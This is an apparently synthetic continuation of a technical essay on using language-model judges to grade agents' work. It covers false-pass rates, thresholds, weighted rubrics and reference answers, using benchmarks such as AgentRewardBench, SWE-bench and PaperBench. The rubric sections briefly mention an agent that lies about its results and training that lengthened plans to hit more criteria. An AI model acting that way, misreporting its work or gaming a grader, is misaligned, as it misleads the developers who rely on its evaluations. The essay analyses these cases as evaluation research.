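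In this case, the correction makes the comparison worse. The true gap between the agents is 10 points, the observed gap is 12.1, and the gap after the wrong correction is 16.8. The observed gap is fairly close because two distortions partly cancel. The judge's mistakes shrink the 10-point gap to 7.2 points, since $t - f$ is 0.72 for the weaker agent. The extra false passes for the stronger agent then add 0.07 × 0.70, or 4.9 points. Dividing by 0.72 undoes the shrinking but enlarges the 4.9 points to 6.8.

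### Web agents: lenient judges and strict scripts

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,302 runs by four web agents. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six experts answered three yes-or-no questions about the runs: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

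The table shows how well 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks identified successes in the 1,106 test runs. Precision is the share of a judge's passes that are correct. The false-pass rates follow from the other figures and the runs' overall success rate of about 27%.

| Judge | What it saw of the pages | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text outline of the last page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
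| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text outline of the last page | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Last screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o with an older prompt | Caption of the last screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 | Text outline of the last page | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o with an older prompt | Last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
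| GPT-4o Mini | Last screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Last screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text outline of the last page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Text outline of the last page | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3, marks from 1 to 5 | Summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |
| Rule-based checks | Not applicable | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |

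No judge reached 70% precision. About 30% of the best judge's passes were wrong, even though it passed only about 13% of failed runs, because failed runs were nearly three times as common as successful ones.

The rule-based checks made the opposite mistake and rejected 44% of the good runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the check failed it because the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

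These errors changed how the agents compared with each other:

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, GPT-4o judge | Success rate, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen. The judge reduced GPT-4o's lead to 3.6 points, and the rules put Qwen ahead. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's figures wouldn't fix this, because the judge overrated Qwen by 9.4 points and Llama by only 0.5.

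The same judge can be good at one yes-or-no question and useless at another. GPT-4o, reading the text outline, found 96.9% of the runs in which the agent repeated itself, with 80.4% precision. It also found 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but with only 7.7% precision. The experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs, so the judge must have flagged roughly 860.

### Phone agents and judges with tools

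Precision figures from the phone study and AgentRewardBench aren't comparable, because 53% of the phone runs had succeeded, twice the share in AgentRewardBench, and this alone raises precision. The most accurate of the newer judges in the phone study used Gemini 3 Flash and read up to 48 screenshots per run. It had an accuracy of 90.9%, a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 96.3%, but it still passed about 15% of failed runs. If only 27% of the runs had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 70%, almost exactly GPT-4o's figure on the web tasks. This doesn't show that judges have stopped improving, because the tasks differ.

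Some mistakes persisted across judge designs. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when using the same model. They found 30 false failures and 18 false passes with GPT-5 mini, and 7 false failures and 71 false passes with Qwen. In most of Qwen's false passes, as in the hotel run, the agent had ignored a constraint, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or had finished only part of the task.

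The phone study also suggests that which error is more harmful depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. F1, which combines precision and recall, strongly predicted whether a judge ranked agents in the same order as people did, while precision alone didn't predict this at all.

False passes may matter more than false failures in training. Wang and colleagues trained two phone agents, each on verdicts from a different judge. Both judges were 88.8% accurate, but GPT-5.2's passes were correct 93.7% of the time and Qwen's 80.2%. At its best point in training, the agent rewarded by GPT-5.2 succeeded on 42.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent rewarded by Qwen. This is weak evidence, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

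Shi and colleagues found that letting judges check the environment with tools raised F1 on AJ-Bench from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With tools, DeepSeek outscored every model tested without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 0.75. The largest gain was on PowerPoint tasks, where GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points. More rounds of tool use also helped, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

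AJ-Bench reports its main results as F1, which combines false passes and false failures, so these results don't show which kind of error tools prevented. F1 also leaves out the runs a judge correctly fails. If half the runs in a test succeed, a judge that passes every run has an F1 of 0.67, so scores around 0.6 can be worse than they look.

### Stronger agents' failures pass more often

In the worked example, the judge passed more of the stronger agent's failed runs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found this pattern in real coding agents. The main test used 35 agents that shared one scaffold, and 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read each issue and the agent's proposed code change (a patch), and decided whether the patch fixed the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests.

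The judges passed a large share of the failed patches, and the share differed enormously between agents:

| Judge | Median false-pass rate | Range across agents | Median false-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The better an agent was, the more of its failed patches the judges accepted. One possible explanation is that strong agents fail only on hard issues, where any patch is difficult to judge. Li controlled for this by comparing each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. Most of the relationship remained:

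| Comparison | Rank correlation between success rate and false passes |
|---|---|
| Plain false-pass rates | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Failed patches for the same issue | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Same issue, without empty patches | 0.78 on average |
| Same issue, eight agents labelled as using another scaffold | 0.94 on average |

After this control, the false-pass rate was still 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the 35 agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this difference was smaller. The judges were therefore worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones when the agent was strong.

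The tests could be wrong, and a strong agent's failed patches might be correct. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' fix. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. However, it didn't disagree more often about strong agents' patches, and adjusting for its disagreements barely changed the correlations. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewers had labelled the patches.

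AgentRewardBench's expert labels suggest the same pattern. Li reanalysed 15 evaluators on its web runs, again comparing failures on the same tasks. All 15 accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failed runs, by an average of 5 points. They accepted failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but the coding tests can't explain this result.

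The cause is still unknown. The judges in the main test never saw the agent's closing message, so strong agents could not have gained false passes there by writing more persuasive ones. When Li added the message in a randomised experiment, it had no clear effect on the false-pass rate, which changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points.

### Comparing a new agent with the old one

Li found that a judge's errors did not fully cancel out when the same judge scored two versions of an agent. The test used 20 pairs of successive coding agents and three judges, giving 60 comparisons. The judged difference between versions was off by 3.8 points on average, and the errors favoured the newer version by an average of 2.8 points. Errors of this size matter because half of the true differences were under five points.

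In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results were inconclusive. In one case, an upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6. Six of the eight upgrades also had a higher success rate in the tests, so not all of them were illusory. The judges were also fairly good at ranking all 35 agents.

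Correcting the new version's pass rate with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. As in the worked example, the formula enlarges any difference between the versions' error rates. The effect was much larger here because the judges' typical values of $t - f$ were only 0.19 to 0.38.

False failures can distort a comparison too. On retail customer-service tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o, according to the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations mentioned the rule,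 but the database check ignored it. The judge may have been stricter than the database check, and a developer would need to decide whether breaking the rule counts as failure before calling these verdicts mistakes.

Li recommends that developers get reliable labels for both versions of an agent on a random sample of the same tasks, with about 40 tasks as a rough minimum. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can then make the estimate slightly more precise. With 80 labelled coding tasks, they narrowed the margin of error by about 5%. Rechecking the judge on a fixed set of old runs can't replace these labels, because it can show that the judge has changed but not that the new agent's failures are harder to spot.

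### Choosing where to put the threshold

A developer can turn a judge's probability of success into a pass or fail by choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false passes, but it also fails more good runs. A graded score works the same way but has fewer possible thresholds. In AgentRewardBench, the judge that scored runs from 1 to 5 passed those with a 4 or 5, and it had the highest false-pass rate of the 12 judges.

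Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, shows how much a threshold can change the apparent quality of a judge. The study tested decision models, which return probabilities for set questions without writing any text, and compared them with ordinary language models. One test used 292 AgentRewardBench runs, of which 92 were successful. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

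| Judge | Threshold | Good runs passed (of 92) | Failed runs passed (of 200) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 0.5 | 81 | 43 | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| Kev-4B | Raised | 27 | 6 | 81.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.5 | 60 | 14 | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.5 | 50 | 6 | 89.3% | 54.3% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had the highest F1 of the 18 judges tested (75.0%), mostly because it passed more runs. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold to match GPT-5.6's precision, it passed fewer than half as many good runs as GPT-5.6 did.

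AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen good run a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC was 0.887 for Kev-4B, 0.918 for GPT-5.6 and 0.933 for Opus.

The threshold also changes the success rate a developer would publish. The true rate was 32%, but Kev-4B's verdicts at 0.5 gave 42% and GPT-5.6's gave 25%.

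If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for acting on a single run depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a false pass costs $c_p$, a false failure costs $c_f$, and the judge gives the run a probability $P$ of success. Passing it has an expected cost of $(1-P)c_p$, and failing it has an expected cost of $Pc_f$. Passing is cheaper when

$$P > \frac{c_p}{c_p + c_f}$$

If booking a non-refundable room by mistake is four times as bad as redoing a good search, the threshold for passing a run should be 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

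### Would a middle level remove the errors?

A third label could mean "partly done" or "cannot tell", and the two would affect errors differently. AgentRewardBench, the phone study and AJ-Bench all label success as yes or no, so they can't show what happens when judges have a middle option. Li and Subramanian also left out the AgentRewardBench runs that experts had marked as unsure, where "cannot tell" would be most useful.

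The closest evidence comes from Li's customer-service test, where four judges split two against two on 27% of 1,240 conversations. A developer who labels these splits "cannot tell" still has to decide how to handle them when calculating a success rate. On the shop tasks, counting them as failures gave a gap between the two agents within 0.5 points of the true one, while counting them as passes exaggerated the gap by 8.3 points. Leaving them out could also bias the comparison, because splits were more common for Claude (31%) than for GPT-4o (23%).

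A "cannot tell" label can remove errors if a better judge or a person then decides those cases. Subramanian tested this on tasks where the judge picked the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the decision model Jev was right 87.5% of the time. Sending the 10% of cases where it was least confident to Opus raised accuracy to 90.7%, close to the 91.7% that Opus achieved alone. Sending a random 10% would have raised it only to 88.0%. On a harder benchmark, 60% of cases had to go to Opus to reach 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Cases that Jev got wrong with high confidence stayed wrong because they were never sent to Opus.

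A "partly done" label would help with the hotel run only if the judge notices that the hotel is non-refundable. A judge that notices the problem but considers it minor might pass the run when it has two labels and choose "partly done" when it has three, which would turn a false pass into a correct label. The third label also creates a second boundary, so the judge could mark a fully successful run as "partly done". A developer who must decide whether to send the list to the traveller still has to count "partly done" as either a pass or a failure, which is the same choice as where to put the threshold.

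## Building a score from many yes-or-no criteria

A developer can split the task into many yes-or-no questions and total the answers instead of adding a third label. The total is a graded score, so the judge can give partial credit without choosing between a 3 and a 4.

The developer gives each criterion a weight, and the judge decides whether the run meets it. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the run meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. This is the *ResearchRubrics* formula without the half marks. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score answers to Chinese legal questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a similar weighted sum as a way to turn a rubric into a training reward.

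The table shows it applied to the hotel run and to a second run, in which the agent finds three suitable hotels but lists them in the chat and sends no email.

| Criterion | Weight | Hotel run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels near the venue | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| All under $150 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| All refundable | 10 | No | Yes |
| Spreadsheet | 3 | Yes | No |
| Email sent | 3 | Yes | No |
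| **Weighted score** | 30 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The weights determine which run scores higher. Negative weights work as before. If falsely calling the hotel refundable had a weight of −8, a hotel run that did so would score 12/30, or 0.40.

### PaperBench and HealthBench

Two OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 did much to establish this method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to write a rubric that divides the whole replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. The judge answers yes or no only for the requirements at the ends of the branches, which total 8,316 across all the papers. Each higher requirement gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

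A tree for the hotel task could have one branch for the choice of hotels, with a weight of 2, and one for delivery, with a weight of 1. The hotel run meets two of the three equally weighted criteria for the choice and both criteria for delivery, so it scores (2 × 0.67 + 1 × 1)/3, or 0.78. If the developer later adds five criteria about the spreadsheet's layout, delivery still counts for a third of the score. In a flat list, every new criterion would reduce the refund requirement's share of the score.

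*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses flat lists. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with weights from −10 to 10.

Both benchmarks tested their judges against people's answers to the same yes-or-no questions. PaperBench's judge, based on o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 on a separate set of human-graded replication attempts. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.71 against physicians and did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

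### How accurately judges answer the questions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuverBench, the largest recent test on agents' work. It contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, 1,615 for research reports and 843 for coding agents' trajectories. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81). Annotators then rechecked the disagreements against the evidence.

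Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet criteria, so a judge that passes every criterion gets 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| People, before rechecking | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were therefore about as accurate as people. The comparison slightly favours people, because their answers helped determine the final labels. The researchers also removed the roughly 6% of source criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so both judges and people would probably do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

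Judges made two main kinds of error. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as full compliance. For example, a judge might find two refundable hotels and answer yes to "all refundable". They also added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. A judge might reject the email, for instance, because it links to the spreadsheet instead of attaching it.

The judges mostly made different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4's strictness also varied by domain. It often treated optional steps as required in coding but accepted near misses in research reports.

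Asking about several criteria in one call is cheaper but can reduce accuracy. On coding trajectories, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

Criteria that need professional judgement are also harder for people. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions to chatbots. Each criterion had to be a true-or-false statement about a single point, on which most readers would agree. To keep the weights consistent, the experts first chose one of six severity levels and then a number within its range. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points are essential, and those worth 1 to 3 are optional.

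On 101 tasks, the researchers compared three judges with two experts per task:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. But the experts' agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.59, despite rules meant to make the criteria objective.

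### Judges that are stricter than experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues found much worse agreement in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They trained a language model to write research plans, using a rubric of ten criteria for each research goal. Machine-learning experts then marked whether the plans met each criterion, with three experts for each of 100 goals. Three judges answered the same questions.

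| Judge | Agreed when experts said "met" | Agreed when experts said "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| GPT-5 | 22–29% | 95–98% |

The ranges cover plans from the model before and after training. The judges rejected at least half of the criteria that most experts considered met. The judges in the previous section, by contrast, often passed failed runs, so a judge that is lenient on whole tasks may not be lenient on individual criteria.

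Goel and colleagues think the judges and experts treated partial fulfilment differently. The experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The study's grading method also makes judges strict, because they must check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient, and mark the criterion as unmet if it violates any of them. If good work had a 90% chance of satisfying each guideline independently, it would satisfy all seven only 48% of the time. The result may therefore reflect this grading method more than how judges behave in general.

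A strict judge can still rank models correctly. The experts marked 73.8% of criteria as met before training and 79.8% after. With GPT-5's error rates, those shares would become roughly 17% and 24%. The order stays the same and the gap is similar, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the plans met few of their requirements.

### Checklists against single scores

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared yes-or-no checklists with numeric ratings, such as 1 to 5. Twelve judge models assessed news summaries and chatbot replies for qualities such as coherence and fluency. The researchers chose which aspects of each quality to check and wrote the initial questions. GPT-4o then added more, bringing the total to about 25 questions per quality for the summaries. A text's score was the share of questions answered "yes".

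| | Single score (G-Eval) | Checklist (CheckEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with people, summaries | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average correlation with people, chatbot replies | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between judges (alpha), summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between judges (alpha), chatbot replies | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The checklist helped most with judges that used the numeric scale badly. On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Two of the 12 judges did worse with the checklist on chatbot replies. All of these models are old, and better judges might gain less.

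The large improvement in agreement can't be credited to the yes-or-no answers alone, because the checklist also replaces one broad question with about 25 specific ones. These questions define "coherence" for the judge and average out some of its mistakes.

Weighting the questions didn't help here. When Lee and colleagues estimated weights from 20% of the summaries, correlations with human judgments barely changed, and the best judge's correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.532. A checklist of 25 similar questions about fluency may not need weights, but the hotel task does because a traveller can tolerate a missing spreadsheet more easily than a room they can't cancel.

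BinEval, the method in *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026), automates more of the process by having a language model write the questions from the task prompt. A judge then answers each question independently. A developer can see which answers lowered a score, which is hard to do with a single mark.

The advantage was larger for legal questions in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*. Scores built from separate criteria correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for single scores. The criteria came from reference answers, so they also gave the judge information about what a correct response should contain. That information could account for much of the gain.

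However, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that adding checklists did not consistently improve evaluations. The items that made evaluations worse often resembled items written by people, so a criterion can look sensible and still be harmful.

### Twenty criteria at 95% accuracy

Small errors on individual criteria have little effect on an average score but a large effect on a rule that every criterion must pass. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and the judge answers each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A flawless run gets an average score of 0.95, with a standard deviation of

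$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20}} \approx 0.049$$

The chance that the judge passes all 20 criteria is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent that never made a mistake would therefore have a published success rate of 36%. To pass a flawless run 95% of the time, the judge would need to be right about each criterion 99.7% of the time.

A lower pass mark creates the opposite problem. The last column below is for a run that truly fails one criterion, like the hotel run:

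| Pass mark | Flawless run passes | Run with one real failure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 36% | 2% |
| 19 of 20 | 74% | 40% |
| 18 of 20 | 92% | 76% |

The graded score doesn't separate these two runs reliably either. The run with one failure averages 0.905, less than one standard deviation below the flawless run. If the judge scores each run once, the flawless run scores higher 63% of the time, they tie 23% of the time, and the flawed run scores higher 14% of the time. Averages over many runs are much more reliable. Over 100 flawless runs, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.005.

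The effect also depends on the rubric's length. On MyPCBench, where tasks have 3 to 13 criteria, a judge that is right on 95% of criteria would give a flawless run a perfect score 86% of the time with 3 criteria and 51% of the time with 13. Rates of perfect scores are therefore not comparable across rubrics of different lengths unless the judge is almost never wrong.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the judge's accuracy on each criterion from 95% to 99.3% if the errors were random. The judge would then pass 86% of flawless runs. In practice, the gain will be smaller. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of voting came within three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

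### When the errors are shared

The 36% figure depends on errors being independent, but a judge that misreads one piece of evidence can get many criteria wrong together. Suppose a judge reads the evidence correctly in nine runs out of ten and answers every question in those runs correctly. In the tenth, it opens an old version of the spreadsheet and gets only half the answers right. Its overall accuracy is still 95%.

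| For a flawless run | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All 20 criteria passed | 36% | 90% |

Shared errors make the all-criteria rule much more accurate for flawless runs, because the mistakes affect fewer of them. They also make the graded score three times as variable. Doubling the number of criteria would reduce the standard deviation by almost a third if errors were independent, but would hardly change it here.

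Shared errors can also produce false passes. A judge that relies on an agent's closing message instead of checking the hotels could mark all 20 criteria as met for a run that accomplished nothing. Adding more criteria wouldn't expose the mistake, because the judge could rely on the same message for those too.

A developer who knows only a judge's accuracy per criterion therefore can't calculate how often it will pass a flawless run. To estimate that, the developer needs whole runs that experts have graded on every criterion. Using several judge models can help, since their mistakes often differ, but not if the same misleading evidence leads them all to the same mistake.

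### When the total gives the wrong answer

A weighted sum lets small successes make up for a serious failure. Suppose the developer adds ten criteria about the spreadsheet's presentation, worth 2 points each, so the maximum rises from 30 to 50. A list that includes a non-refundable hotel but meets all ten presentation criteria scores 40/50, or 0.80. A list of three suitable hotels that meets only four of the presentation criteria scores 38/50, or 0.76. PRBench's weights allow the same thing, because four optional extras worth 3 points each outweigh an essential criterion worth 10.

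One remedy is to make some criteria mandatory, so that failing one sets the score to zero. This protects the traveller but increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. In the 20-criteria example with independent errors, making one criterion mandatory lowers a flawless run's average score from 0.95 to about 0.90 and raises the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.21. With three mandatory criteria, 14% of flawless runs would score zero. The rule also discards partial credit, as it did for the consulting reports that scored zero because of a single criterion.

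Negative weights penalise serious mistakes without discarding the rest of the score, but they work only if the judge can recognise those mistakes. On the web-agent tasks, only 7.7% of the runs that GPT-4o flagged for side effects had any, so a penalty based on its answers would mostly have lowered the scores of runs without side effects.

The developer also needs a rule for negative totals. If they are raised to zero, an agent that does nothing ties with one that does nothing and lies about it. When Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria, they avoid this tie by rescaling totals so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With the five hotel criteria and the −8 penalty, totals range from −8 to 30, so an agent that does nothing gets 8/38, or 0.21, only because it didn't lie.

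Overlapping criteria count the same mistake more than once. If a rubric includes both "all the hotels are refundable" and "the guest can cancel every booking without charge", one nonrefundable hotel fails both. Both Chen and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues tell their experts to avoid such repetition. Some overlap may be harmless in a long list. When people removed one or two redundant questions for each quality from CheckEval's lists, the scores' correlation with human ratings hardly changed. Arranging the criteria in a tree limits double counting, because repeated criteria in one branch can't increase that branch's share of the total, but the developer still has to choose the branches and their weights.

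Some criteria are matters of degree. "Near the venue" could mean a walk of five minutes or 25. A fixed limit of 15 minutes makes the answer clear, but a 16-minute walk then fails completely. The developer could instead ask whether the walk is under 10, under 20 and under 30 minutes, giving a 15-minute walk two points out of three. This creates a graded scale from binary questions, but it requires more questions, which overlap by design. A three-level criterion, as in *ResearchRubrics*, does much the same with one question.

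Lee and colleagues saw this weakness in their own method. When chatbot replies were poor, the checklist often gave all of them similarly low scores for their use of source facts, while the numeric scale separated them better. They also expect yes-or-no answers to work less well on long texts, where one half can be coherent and the other confused. An agent's report can be that long.

A list can also miss what makes work good. Three hotels might meet every written requirement, yet one might be above a nightclub. Longer lists catch more of these problems, but no list can cover everything, and long ones are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 legal questions, or roughly $177 per question.

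Gaps in a list of criteria matter more when a model is trained on it. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, training made the plans much longer, since a longer plan can address more criteria, so they limited plans to 750 words. In the final comparison, experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall and 77.1% for meeting the requirements, but only 36.4% for feasibility. The seven guidelines included cost and effort, but the small model that graded the plans during training was bad at judging them. A criterion therefore improves the work only if the judge can assess it.

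A developer can catch some of these omissions by asking the judge for a separate overall verdict, such as whether a traveller could book from the list as it stands. The judge can then fail a list because of the nightclub even if the list meets every criterion. But this adds another judgement, with its own false passes and false failures, on a question broad enough for experts to disagree about. The developer also has to decide what to do when the verdict and the score conflict. If the verdict always overrides the score, the criteria only explain or rank the work. If the score always overrides the verdict, the verdict can at best show which criteria are missing from the rubric.

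## What level descriptions and reference answers do to the score

A judge needs a standard to decide whether a run meets a criterion or which mark it deserves. That standard can contain up to four things, and experiments on "the rubric" often change several of them at once.

| Part of the rubric | In the hotel task |
|---|---|
| The quality to judge | "How well does the work meet the request?" |
| Level descriptions | "2: The user receives a list, but only one or two of its hotels meet every requirement." |
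| Worked examples | A past run with its mark, such as a list of three hotels over $150, marked 1 |
| A reference answer | A full-credit spreadsheet for the same request |

Naming a quality doesn't guarantee the judge scores that quality alone. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) altered the internal states of 25 small models as they scored English essays. When an essay had bad grammar, a change aimed at vocabulary moved its score about as much as one aimed at grammar. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, so current judges may separate qualities better.

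### A four-level scale for the hotel task

Suppose two judges must mark the hotel run from 1 to 4, with 4 the best, and their prompt contains no other guidance. Both notice the non-refundable hotel. One gives the run a 3 because that is its only flaw. The other gives it a 2 because the user asked for refundable rooms and can't rely on the list. The prompt provides no basis for choosing between the two marks.

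The developer then describes the levels:

| Mark | Description |
|---|---|
| 4 | The user receives, by email, a spreadsheet of three hotels that meet every requirement. |
| 3 | The user receives a list of three hotels that meet every requirement, but not as an emailed spreadsheet. |
| 2 | The user receives a list, but only one or two of its hotels meet every requirement. |
| 1 | The user receives no list, or none of its hotels meets every requirement. |

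The hotel run now gets a 2. The run that found three suitable hotels but only listed them in the chat gets a 3, although it scored lower than the hotel run when all five criteria had equal weights. Another developer could reasonably write descriptions that reverse the two marks. Writing level descriptions means deciding what matters most, so that each judge doesn't have to.

They settle some disagreements and leave others open:

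| Disagreement | Do the descriptions settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is one non-refundable hotel a small slip or a serious failure? | Yes, the run gets a 2 |
| Is a missing email worse than an unsuitable hotel? | Yes, it is less serious |
| Does a crashed run deserve less than a list of three unsuitable hotels? | Yes, both get a 1 |
| Is a 25-minute walk "near" the venue? | No, the rubric needs a limit |
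| Does "free cancellation until 6 June" count as refundable? | No, the rubric needs a definition |
| Is this particular hotel refundable? | No, the judge has to check |

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) measured how much definitions help on a different task, placing Middle Eastern political parties on scales from −10 to +10. Eight language models scored the same 204 positions, first with only the two ends of each scale named and then with written definitions. The average gap between two models' scores fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points, so most of the disagreement remained.

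Some of the disagreement came from questions that the definitions left open. Nine models scored whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government and now runs the country, is for or against "the regime". Five gave it −9 or −10, and four gave it between 7 and 8. Their answers agreed on the facts but applied "the regime" to different governments. Gara argues that choosing one of them would be a political judgement. A developer has more freedom and can decide what "refundable" means for the test.

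### Removing the criteria or the reference answer

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* tested which parts of a prompt help a judge agree with people. Its main dataset, BiGGen-Bench, covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use, and each item has handwritten criteria and a reference answer worth 5 out of 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored every response five times, and the researchers compared the average with human scores. They also measured repeatability by calculating Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores.

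| What the judge received | Correlation with people, GPT-4o | Correlation with people, Llama | Alpha, GPT-4o | Alpha, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.908 | 0.806 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.896 | 0.758 |

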